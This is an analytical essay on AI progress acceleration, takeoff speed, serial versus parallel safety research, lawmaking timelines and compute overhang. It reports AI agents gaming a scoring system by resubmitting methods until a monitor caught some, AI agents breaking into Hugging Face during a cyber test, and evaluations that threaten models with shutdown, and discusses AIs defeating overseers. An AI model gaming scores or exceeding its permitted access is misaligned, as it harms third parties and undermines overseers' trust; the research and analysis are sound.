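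The result depends on which models one counts. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single step up at Mythos, with no change in pace before or after it. Only Anthropic's unreleased models make the trend look steeper.

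Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees with many of METR's conclusions. He says publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but Anthropic chose what to redact, and it also benefits if investors believe in the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation for its access.

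Anthropic formally defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with the automation of research as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

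Progress most likely sped up across the industry in 2024 and again at Anthropic after October 2025. The second speedup doesn't yet show in the best public models.

### What a bend says about arrival dates

A steeper curve doesn't show what made it steeper. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. When Mythos Preview came out, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

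Even if training compute doesn't explain faster AI progress, increased spending might, because money also pays for staff, data, experiments and the chips that run AI systems doing research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. They suggest that companies could separate the effects of labour and computing power by randomly assigning teams different amounts of each. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

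If METR is right in guessing that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, and Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times the old pace, then about 38% of its current progress comes from AI. The extra progress is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is 0.72, which is 38% of 1.9. The table below repeats this calculation for other estimates of the pace. The last column assumes that AI's share of the acceleration was 80% for a whole year, so its figures are probably too high.

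| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Share of current progress from AI | Time gained from AI in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 7% | 1 month |
| 1.4 times | 23% | 4 months |
| 1.9 times | 38% | 9 months |
| 2.9 times | 52% | 18 months |

Martin's growth model converts these shares into arrival dates. This example compares a gradual path with the same abruptness setting as before (d = 0.5) and a sudden path whose threshold is four times today's capability, assuming capability is now doubling every year. If AI supplies 38% of progress today, the gradual path's threshold is about three times today's capability, and the gradual path reaches it about 11 months before the sudden path reaches its own threshold. If AI supplies only 7%, the gradual path's threshold is almost seven times today's capability and its lead shrinks to just over a month. Current evidence is compatible with either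 share.

Cotra calculates from the same data that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. One year of faster progress at one company can't show whether the acceleration compounds.

Even perfect data on the past four years couldn't show when a leap would have come in a world where early AI wasn't useful, because the data come only from a world where it was. If the leap needed the same discoveries and as many chips as gradual progress does, that world might now be a year or two behind ours, because developers would have lacked AI's help and most of the money. If the leap needed only one insight and the chips of 2022, it could have come already, even if earlier systems had earned very little.

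## Counting calendar years and serial research time

If a gradual path reaches the danger threshold 11 months early, everyone preparing for it has 11 fewer calendar months. Whether researchers can finish a particular piece of work in that time also depends on how many people work on it and how much of it has to be done in sequence.

Researcher-years measure the amount of work. Thirty people working for ten years supply 300 researcher-years, and so do 300 people working for one year. The unit is useful for budgets and hiring, but it can mislead anyone with a deadline, because some work can't be done in parallel. If one theorist needs a year to find the right concept and another needs a year to build a method on it, the method will take two years however many colleagues they have. Those two years are serial research time, the shortest time in which anyone could finish.

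### A programme with both kinds of work

A simple formula combines the two:

time needed = serial steps + total remaining work ÷ number of researchers

Suppose a safety programme has three years of serial steps, followed by 300 researcher-years of work that people can do in parallel, such as testing models. With 100 researchers, the programme takes 3 + 300/100, or 6 years. With 1,000, it takes 3 + 300/1,000, or 3.3 years, which is still more than half as long.

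The next table compares these results with the preparation windows on the three invented paths used earlier.

| Path | Window | 100 researchers (6 years) | 1,000 researchers (3.3 years) | Fewest researchers who could finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 4 years | Too late | In time | 300 |
| Sudden, same end | 8.5 years | In time | In time | 55 |
| Sudden, same start | 3 years | Too late | Too late | No number is enough |

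The number of researchers needed (last column) rises steeply as the window shrinks towards three years. It is 600 for a window of 3.5 years and 3,000 for one of 3.1 years.

On the gradual path, useful AI may alarm people early and draw them into safety research. If this expands the field from 100 people to 1,000, they can finish this programme within four years, just as the smaller field can finish it within 8.5 years on the sudden path with the same end. But earlier alarm can make up only for lost parallel work, not for lost serial work. If the programme has five serial years instead of three, 1,000 people need 5.3 years and miss the four-year window, while 100 people on that sudden path need 8 years and still finish in time.

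In this example, the choice between those two paths therefore matters most for programmes that need between 4 and 8.5 serial years of research. A programme that needs less than 4 can still finish on time on the gradual path if it hires enough people, and one that needs more than 8.5 will be late on both.

The formula also assumes that the parallel work can't start until the serial steps are finished. If both could be done at the same time, 100 researchers might finish in about three years. Starting the parallel work early can therefore save as much time as hiring more researchers, unless a new concept makes the early work useless.

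### Why the hardest work might be serial

Safety research would be at a particular disadvantage if it had more serial steps than building AI. Yudkowsky (2013) argued that it does in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, where FAI means "Friendly AI", which reliably pursues good goals. He thought safe AI would depend on mathematics and a long sequence of insights, whereas developers could cobble unsafe AI together from many pieces using sheer computing power. Faster economic growth would then favour unsafe AI. He said he would rather live in a world where unsafe AI was due in 2055 than in 2035.

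In a comment, Wei Dai gave a numerical example of how economic growth could shorten the time left to prepare. He supposed that unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and that each year people do 10 units towards unsafe AI and one towards safe AI. Without economic growth, unsafe AI arrives after 100 years. If growth increases both kinds of work by 5% a year, unsafe AI arrives after about 35 years.

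Safety researchers have done 100 of their 2,000 units by then in either case, because they always work at a tenth of the speed. Growth therefore doesn't reduce their researcher-years, but it removes about 65 calendar years in which something might have changed the outcome. Dai thought growth might make such a change more likely in any given year, but not by enough to make up for the lost years.

Nate Soares of MIRI applied similar reasoning to individual researchers in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Some people had told him that their research was good on balance because it advanced alignment more than AI capabilities. He rejected this argument with another invented example, in which alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 are four projects that each take 25 years, however many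 people join. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if researchers get all 900 parallel person-years in exchange. The example assumes that both kinds of work go on at once, since otherwise even 26 years would be too short.

Soares expects that many people could study how an AI system thinks in parallel, given good enough tools for looking inside it. He expects finding the right concepts for minds and goals to be serial work. He compares it to general relativity, which he thinks needed someone to retreat for years and rebuild the basic ideas. He also suspects that some fields advance only when a new generation grows up with the old framework and sees what is wrong with it. If alignment needs three such generational changes, five years of worldwide attention at the end won't be enough.

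Soares imagines a capabilities researcher answering that the best minds will turn to alignment once a dangerous system exists, so there will be many more researcher-years even if there are few calendar years. He replies that this assumes there is little serial work to do. He also doubts the world could wait for long at that point, because several groups tend to make the same discovery and companies are bad at keeping secrets.

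His numbers are only illustrative, but a 25-year project would not finish within any of the three windows in the earlier table. Someone who believes that alignment needs that long should want AI to arrive decades later, and has little reason to care whether it arrives gradually or suddenly.

The historical examples are also weak evidence about how much of alignment work is serial. A commenter pointed out that they all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering speeds up greatly in wartime, when governments put many more people on it. Another commenter replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that large numbers of engineers could help only after somebody works out how to solve it in principle. This reply is reasonable if alignment does need that theoretical step first.

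A third commenter noted that whether capabilities research uses up serial time depends on how AI itself gets built. Work that developers could have done in parallel anyway may not bring dangerous AI much closer, but an advance that everyone else was waiting for would.

### The case for parallel work

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is much more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). His team measures alignment by having one AI model try to lure another into misbehaving, for example by threatening it with an imminent shutdown that it can avoid only by harming people. A third model grades the result. On this imperfect measure, the Claude model released in September 2025 was much better aligned than the May models, and the November model was better still. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced one kind of misbehaviour, which the team calls agentic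 misalignment, to almost nothing.

These gains took about six months and didn't require a new theory of minds. Leike also reports that Claude now writes almost all the team's research code and reads most of the transcripts. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If they valued the tools correctly, the tools helped a team as much as hiring 11–33% more people.

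Decisions that need research taste take up a very small part of his team's time. If AI proves bad at them, he suggests letting it try many ideas, discarding the uninteresting results and repeating the rest. Trying ideas in parallel would then partly replace insights that have to come one after another.

Although the tasks left to people take a small share of the time, they limit the overall speed-up here too, and a decision that takes an hour can hold up months of work that depends on it.

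Leike says his team is still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. The team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks that have no clear right answer and made little progress. He hopes people will only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust with the rest of the work, including aligning superintelligence. If he is right, people might have little serial work to finish before the danger threshold, even if aligning superintelligence takes a great deal of it.

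A reader's comment under his essay raises a problem with counting AI systems as researchers. Human researchers make different mistakes and catch one another's, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand copies could test a thousand ideas at once and still all miss the same errors, so they would count as fewer than a thousand people in the bottom of the formula.

Christiano has been less worried than Soares about trading time for people. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that speeding up safety and capabilities work together makes little difference to the long term, because it mostly makes everything happen sooner. He would welcome a world with twice as many AI researchers if half of them cared about the long term, though he admitted that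 it would leave less time to think about alignment. The trade is good for work that can be done in parallel, but extra people can't replace a serial step that there is no longer time to complete.

The serial steps may also get shorter. Katja Grace, founder of AI Impacts, argued in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, her 2013 reply to Yudkowsky, that economic growth lets each person get more done in a working life, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done separately. She compares this to slowing time down, but accepts that the argument could fail if growth speeds up most activities without helping people think and prepare.

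Her condition matters when AI tools speed up research. The programme with five serial years and 300 researcher-years of parallel work takes 1,000 people 5.3 years, which is too long for the gradual path. If AI halves the time for both parts, they finish in about 2.7 years, comfortably early. If it halves only the parallel part, they need about 5.2 years and are still late. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith describes a similar imbalance. The scenarios that scare him most are those in which AI does capabilities research very quickly while safety still depends on slow, scarce humans.

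Leike has better evidence than Soares about current systems, since his team has measured results and Soares relies on analogies. But Leike's evidence covers only models that people can still understand. Parallel work and a larger field may be enough if the danger threshold is at or below that level. If people need a theory of much more capable minds before AI reaches that threshold, Leike's results are little help in estimating how long the theory will take.

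### How many researchers there are

In 2022, about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 100 on governance, policy and advocacy. By September 2025, those numbers had risen to about 600 and 500. The number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. At that rate, the technical field would now have a little over 700 people.

These estimates are rough. They add up staff at known organisations, so they miss many academics and company employees whose work helps with safety but isn't labelled as safety work. The 2025 count lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but one of its researchers put the number nearer 18. The count can also be too high. It lists 25 people at another centre, where a member thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on governing transformative AI.

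Growth at the recent rate would not be enough for the small field in the earlier example to finish in time. If its 100 researchers increase by 21% a year, there are 177 of them by the end of the three serial years. They need almost a year and a half to do the remaining 300 researcher-years, so they finish after about 4.5 years, half a year too late on the gradual path. To finish in four years, the field would have to grow by about 37% a year. An alarm halfway through the window would have to produce much faster growth.

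Soares's claim that parallel work isn't the bottleneck also depends on the size of the field. In a less tidy version of his example, only a tenth of the people do the parallel work correctly, and only half the time. A field of 600 people then contributes 30 useful person-years a year and needs 30 years to supply the 900 required, which is longer than his serial projects take. If the field grows 21% a year, it needs about ten years. So serial time becomes the bottleneck in his example only if the field keeps growing.

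Very few people do the kind of theory that Soares considers most serial. The 2025 count lists eight active researchers in agent foundations, the study of what goals and agency are in general, and four in a separate group for theoretical safety research. MIRI closed its own research group in 2024 and turned to advocacy. More theorists wouldn't necessarily finish the serial steps sooner, but if almost nobody works on those steps, the years available for them pass without progress.

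### How long laws take

Governance has serial steps too. A legislature has to draft, debate and vote on a law, and regulators need time to hire staff and write guidance. The European Union's AI Act shows how long this can take.

| Step | Date | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3.3 |
| Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4.3 |
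| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5.3 |
| First duties for high-risk uses begin | December 2027 | 6.6 |
| Remaining high-risk duties begin | August 2028 | 7.3 |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them, days before the earlier duties were due to start.

If the EU proposed a similar act at the start of 2027 and took just as long, it could enforce rules for general-purpose models from about spring 2032. In the invented example, AI crosses the danger threshold more than a year before then on the gradual path, and three years after then on the sudden path with the same end. Hiring more officials might speed up the drafting, but it wouldn't remove the negotiations and votes.

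But lawmakers have more control over serial time than theorists do, because they can vote to shorten a transition period, while theorists can't choose to discover a concept sooner. Two of the 5.3 years were a transition period that the EU chose to give companies and regulators. Without it, enforcement could have begun after 3.3 years, within the gradual path's four-year window. Lawmakers can also add time, as the postponement in July shows.

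A narrower law can take much less time. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. According to WXXI News, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, just over a year and a half after the vote. That would fit within any of the three windows. A state that waits for an alarm can still pass such a law in time if the alarm comes a couple of years before the danger.

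Work done before an alarm can also shorten the response to it. The EU's original proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during negotiations, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. This might have taken longer without a draft to start from.

### Education and institutions

Some preparation takes so long to produce results that it must begin well before anyone knows exactly what it will be for. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord explains which work to do early. Research on a specific danger, though, is often better done late, when people can see the danger more clearly. Ord thought research done decades ahead might be less than a tenth as valuable as the same work done later, because it could so easily address the wrong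 problem.

Education is worth doing early because a skill learned early is useful for longer. Recruiting people who will recruit others is also worth doing early. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that growing too fast might change the movement's values or make it collapse. Money, political influence and general skills are worth building up early too, since people can use them for whatever turns out to matter.

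He recognised serial depth as another reason to start early, and compared it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish one storey before starting the next. But he was least sure about this reason. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, much less than the decades in Soares's example.

When Ord was writing, surveyed experts gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by about 2040, or by about 2050 according to leading researchers, so he was planning for 25 to 35 years. If only four years are left, the dangers are easier to see and movement-building has less time to produce results, so his reasoning supports much more direct research now. Moving the forecast danger threshold from 2035 to 2031 therefore changes which work is worth doing, as well as how much people can finish.

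Institutions can grow faster than this might suggest. The largest technical employer in the 2025 count, the UK's AI Security Institute, was two years old and had about 50 people in technical work. The European AI Office, founded in 2024, had about as many in governance. Both governments acted after ChatGPT made AI a political issue, so alarm can evidently produce new institutions within a couple of years. These institutions could hire quickly in part because universities and companies had already trained suitable people.

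Training those people takes longer than opening an office. A student who starts a five-year doctorate at the beginning of 2027 will finish at the beginning of 2032. On the invented paths, AI crosses the danger threshold a year before the student finishes if takeoff is gradual, and three and a half years after if takeoff is sudden and ends on the same date as the gradual one.

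## Counting the time spent with capable systems

The tables so far give every year of preparation equal weight. But someone who studied AI safety in 2015 had to guess what dangerous AI would look like, whereas someone working just before the danger threshold can experiment on a slightly weaker version of it. If the later researcher learns several times as much in a year, a short window that includes time with capable systems could be more useful than a long one that doesn't.

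### Why a later year may be worth more

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord describe early safety work as near-sighted. Nobody knows exactly what form powerful AI will take, so research aimed at one form may not help with the one that arrives. A slow takeoff would give researchers a period when they understood the threat much better and could aim their work at it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this could make the work several times more valuable. Ord's higher guess, tenfold or more, was about dangers decades away.

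Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought public attention might matter even more. If the danger seemed imminent, safety work could get as much support as work on climate change, and the amount of it might increase hundreds of times over. But one more person adds less when many others are already working on a problem. They therefore advised safety researchers to concentrate on fast takeoffs, in which few others would have time to help, though they still wanted the world to push for a slow one.

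Rose Hadshar and Max Dalton, who tried to reconstruct Altman's case for short timelines and slow takeoff without fully accepting it, list three kinds of work that go better during takeoff. Safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems. Governments, which usually regulate in response to something, can see what they are regulating. The public can adapt by learning to use AI well and to counter its harmful effects.

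The benefits for regulation and adaptation are less certain than the benefit for research. If lawmakers begin only when capable systems appear, they may not have time to pass even a law as narrow as New York's RAISE Act. Living with AI for years could also make people complacent, because warnings sound less credible after each year without a catastrophe. Businesses that have come to depend on AI will resist restrictions on it.

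Christiano's rough estimate in 2023 was that, overall, a day close to powerful AI is worth about two days now. He guessed that most of the safety community's research was worth a tenth or less of research done close to a catastrophe. He reasoned that researchers can properly study a failure, such as a model deceiving the people who train it, only in systems capable enough to exhibit it. He thought it fairly likely that he would later decide really good safety work hadn't started by 2023.

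He said "most" because he expected the average to be better. A few early projects matter a lot, and his own may be one of them. From 2017 he worked on training AI with human ratings of its answers, a method that OpenAI later used in ChatGPT. He defends that work partly by arguing that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has put the basic solutions into practice.

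In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson also expects work on the last harmless systems to be especially useful, because they will resemble the dangerous ones in structure and behaviour. But the resemblance may be weakest where it matters most, since a model that can't yet deceive its overseers might behave well for reasons that disappear once it can.

Education, recruitment and some other work are worth more when done early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a strong AI safety community in China, which will probably take a long time.

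### What AI can already do for safety research

Capable systems can also do some of the research themselves. Two experiments from the summer of 2026 tested how much of it they can do now, with very different results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and inventing claims that a source doesn't support. For each behaviour, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, then repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour and received a score.

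A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result. The score combined three to five tests, and a method scored zero unless it improved the result on every one. The agents never saw the test questions, and the experimenters kept back a further test to check the results without telling the agents. They also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

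For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved the model on the hidden test. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with two and a half years' experience on average, each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

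Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers had one attempt and no feedback, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have done well by luck. A fairer test compared 30 runs where the agents started from a human idea with 30 where they chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. For problems this well defined, people may already be more useful for choosing the tests than for suggesting solutions.

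But the agents depended on earlier human research. They mostly tried variations on whatever method was prominent in the literature, and for the behaviour of agreeing with false beliefs, 98% of their attempts used the same basic approach. When the experimenters removed the literature survey in a single trial on that behaviour, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. Some early work that looks nearly worthless now may become valuable when AI can build on it.

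Another of their experiments is closer to what would happen during takeoff, because a weaker model helped to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it raised that model's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released. The score may overstate how well the method works, because it came from simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and Sonnet had been working to improve results on those conversations.

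A monitor caught agents cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might have evaded the monitor more often.

All ten behaviours already had tests and appeared in small models, so researchers could study them without waiting for a system near the danger threshold. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when AI works on a task for days, so each experiment will take far longer than half an hour. They worry that safety will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

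Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a much less well-defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect changes in the data reaching a certain kind of model. Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for using the model, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work.

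They gave it 2 out of 6 for the first paper and 1 out of 6 for the second, both clear rejections. The AI had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, which most colleagues surveyed beforehand had thought it could not do. It also produced a few minor findings that interested the authors. But it abandoned its most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests, and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers criticised the design of its experiments, it added caveats to its claims. It left more than half its budget for using the model unspent.

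Two papers are a very small sample, and neither set of graders was impartial. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Bias probably doesn't explain the result, though, because the AI's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Kirgis and colleagues point out, however, that a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

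AI therefore makes research much faster once somebody has turned a problem into a test, but it is still poor at working out what to test. Better systems will probably narrow that gap before AI reaches the danger threshold. Developers will also be able to use those systems to make AI more capable, so a year in which safety research is five times as productive may help less than it sounds.

Help from AI could even make a later year harmful. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues consider what could go wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage the research. Many questions in alignment research have no clear right answer, so the AI's work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident that their next system was safe when it wasn't. If that confidence led them to release a system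 they would otherwise have held back, it would have been better not to do the research.

### How long the useful period lasts

On the gradual path in the running example, AI becomes transformative at year 3 and crosses the danger threshold at year 4. Researchers therefore have only one year to learn from transformative systems that can't yet cause a catastrophe. They can keep learning after that, but they may not get a chance to correct a serious mistake. On the two sudden paths they don't get that year, because AI becomes transformative and dangerous at the same moment.

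In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for the period when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but not capable enough to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. He isn't sure people will be able to benefit from it, especially for long. A system that could solve alignment on its own might well be able to defeat its overseers too. The sweet spot is more plausible for more modest kinds of help, such as running experiments or finding security flaws. The period ends when AI can overcome the countermeasures, so better monitoring could lengthen it without slowing AI down.

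OpenAI's classifications give a rough idea of how short this time could be. Its safety rules define two levels of dangerous cyber capability, High and Critical. According to its system card, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High. Just under seven months later, on 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*.

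The true gap could be shorter, because OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution, and by 7 August it had already said it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra. The labels also cover only one kind of danger at one company, and a model rated Critical may not be able to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI released Astra with restrictions on its cyber abilities, so the public version may be less dangerous than the label suggests if those restrictions hold. Still, seven months is less than the one year in the running example, and progress may be faster by the time AI reaches the danger threshold.

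The period between High and Critical was not entirely safe either. Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their cyber abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. This was six weeks before OpenAI classified any model as Critical. Testing is one of the main reasons to want more time with capable systems, but this test harmed another company before OpenAI knew about the attack.

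The break-in also brought some of the benefits people expect from time with capable systems. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported on 18 August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI, METR and the safety organisation Redwood published reports on what happened. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the breach.

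Policymakers were paying attention within three months of the break-in, but binding rules take longer. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

### Weighting the years

A simple way to compare windows that contain different kinds of year is to choose a weight, w, for time with capable systems. Each earlier year counts as 1, and each year with capable systems counts as w until AI crosses the danger threshold:

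value of the window = earlier years + w × years with capable systems

On the gradual path this gives 3 + w. The sudden paths have no time with capable systems, so their values stay at 8.5 and 3 whatever the weight.

| Weight on a year with capable systems | Gradual | Sudden, same end | Sudden, same start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 8.5 | 3 |
| 5.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 13 | 8.5 | 3 |

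The gradual path always beats the sudden path with the same start. It beats the sudden path with the same end only when the weight exceeds 5.5, because it has 5.5 fewer earlier years and one more year with capable systems. The gradual path is far behind the latter with Christiano's factor of two for time as a whole, but well ahead with his factor of ten for most safety research.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's phrase "several times more valuable" could also mean a weight above or below the break-even point. Their point about attention may decide which, since the weight on a calendar year depends on how much work people do in it as well as how useful the work is. Suppose that each hour of research becomes three times as useful and that alarm doubles the number of researchers. If twice as many people achieve twice as much, the weight is 6 and the gradual path wins. If they get in one another's way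 and achieve only one and a half times as much, the weight is 4.5 and the gradual path loses.

We can more easily judge whether a weight of 5.5 is realistic by asking how much risk a year of work removes. Bostrom does this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he examines how long people now alive should want to wait before anyone launches superintelligence. He considers several rates of safety progress, including 10% and 50% reductions in the remaining risk each year.

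Suppose that an early year removes 10% of the remaining risk, a year with capable systems removes 50%, and both paths start with the same risk. The gradual path has 36% of its original risk left after three early years and one year with capable systems. The sudden path with the same endpoint has 41% left after 8.5 early years. The two paths would have equal risk left if the year with capable systems removed 44%.

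Removing 44% of the risk in a year seems possible if most of the risk comes from failures that people can turn into tests, like the ten that Chen and colleagues studied, but unlikely if most of it comes from failures that nobody has identified, given how badly AI did on the open-ended questions.

The required weight also depends heavily on how long the useful period lasts. If it lasts seven months instead of a year, and AI still crosses the danger threshold at year 4, the weight has to be about 8.7. If it lasts two years, a weight of 3.25 is enough. With a weight of 2, the gradual path would still come out behind even if capable systems were available for all four years, because four years counted double are worth only 8.

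The required weight is lower in Davidson's simulations. There, a takeoff two years longer brought full automation about three years closer, leaving about five fewer years before takeoff. The slower takeoff therefore gives more weighted time to prepare if the weight is more than 2.5. But this counts the whole of takeoff as useful time. If AI becomes dangerous partway through, the slower takeoff adds less than two useful years and needs a higher weight.

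The choice of when the useful period ends can by itself decide which path comes out ahead. If we count up to superintelligence instead of the danger threshold, the gradual path has three earlier years and six later ones, while the sudden path that ends at the same time has 8.5 earlier years and half a later year. Both total nine years, so giving later years any weight above 1 puts the gradual path ahead. People who say that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it may be relying on this way of counting, even though AI on the gradual path could cause a catastrophe during five of the six later years.

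A single weight also hides differences between kinds of work. A team that tests models for known failures might reasonably use a weight of 10 and prefer the gradual path. A group building up AI safety research in China might use a weight below 1 and prefer the sudden path with the same end. A theorist with five years of serial research left would also prefer the sudden path, because that work can't be done in four years, whatever the weight.

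## Allowing for overhang when progress is slowed or sped up

A company or government can only speed up or slow down parts of AI development, not swap one whole path for another, and the time it gains or loses may be partly offset later. After a one-year ban on large training runs, for example, developers may soon make up much of the lost progress because of an overhang, meaning unused potential that people can quickly turn into capability.

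### Chips, money and known techniques

A chip overhang grows when the world's supply of computing power rises faster than developers' use of it to train AI. Under *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, one commenter imagined that investors ignore AI for another 20 years while computing power keeps getting cheaper. If the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, it falls by a factor of 256, so what first cost $7 trillion would cost about $27 billion. Somebody would eventually try training a large model, and a single project could then quickly pass through levels of capability that the industry would otherwise have taken years to reach.

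Money can be an overhang too, if investors could pay for much larger training runs than anyone is attempting. Christiano thought it significantly better for transformative AI to arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion. A developer that succeeds with $1 billion could soon raise ten times as much for the next system. Another tenfold increase after a $10 billion run would require $100 billion and far more chips, so it would probably take longer.

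Developers may also neglect a technique they already know about. In 2023, Christiano worried about this happening with agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. If companies were spending billions on training models but only millions on the software that turns them into agents, a small extra investment could greatly improve what AI can do, a situation he called "dry tinder".

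These kinds of potential turn into capability at different speeds. A few engineers can put a neglected technique to use in weeks. Existing chips can start on a new training run almost as soon as somebody allows it. Money takes longer if it first has to pay for new factories and data centres.

The earlier estimates give a rough idea of how much of a delay continued chip buying could undo. Bigger training runs were adding about 10 points a year to the best scores on Epoch AI's index, and better algorithms about 7. Suppose a one-year ban stops both, but developers keep buying chips as planned. When the ban ends, they can train on the chips they would have had anyway and quickly recover the 10 points. They still lack the 7 points from algorithms. At the earlier combined rate of 17 points a year, the ban has delayed AI by about five months instead of twelve.

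A reader of Hadshar and Lintz's essay on Altman's strategy reached a similar figure in 2023 by assuming that hardware and algorithms matter about equally. Under that assumption, a pause would gain six months at today's level of AI and lose three months at a higher level. The reader added that researchers would have skipped work on algorithms, so the world would reach the dangerous level without the knowledge that work would have produced, some of it useful for safety.

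Both estimates depend on what people do during the pause. Developers will recover more than 10 points when the pause ends if researchers keep improving algorithms in small experiments, and less if chip buyers cancel their orders.

### What a speed-up gives back

Christiano applied the same reasoning to speeding AI up. In 2023 he guessed that if better agents brought AI progress forward by one day, about half a day would come back later, because developers would have fewer easy improvements left to make. Call the share that comes back the clawback, s, and suppose that a day later on is worth r times as much as a day now. Then, measured in today's days,

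net gain from a one-day speed-up = s × r − 1

The 1 represents the day lost now, and s × r is the value of the time regained later. With his guesses of s = 0.5 and r = 2, the net gain is zero. He was sympathetic to values of s from 0 to 0.9, which give very different results.

| Clawback (s) | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 10 | r needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | None is enough |
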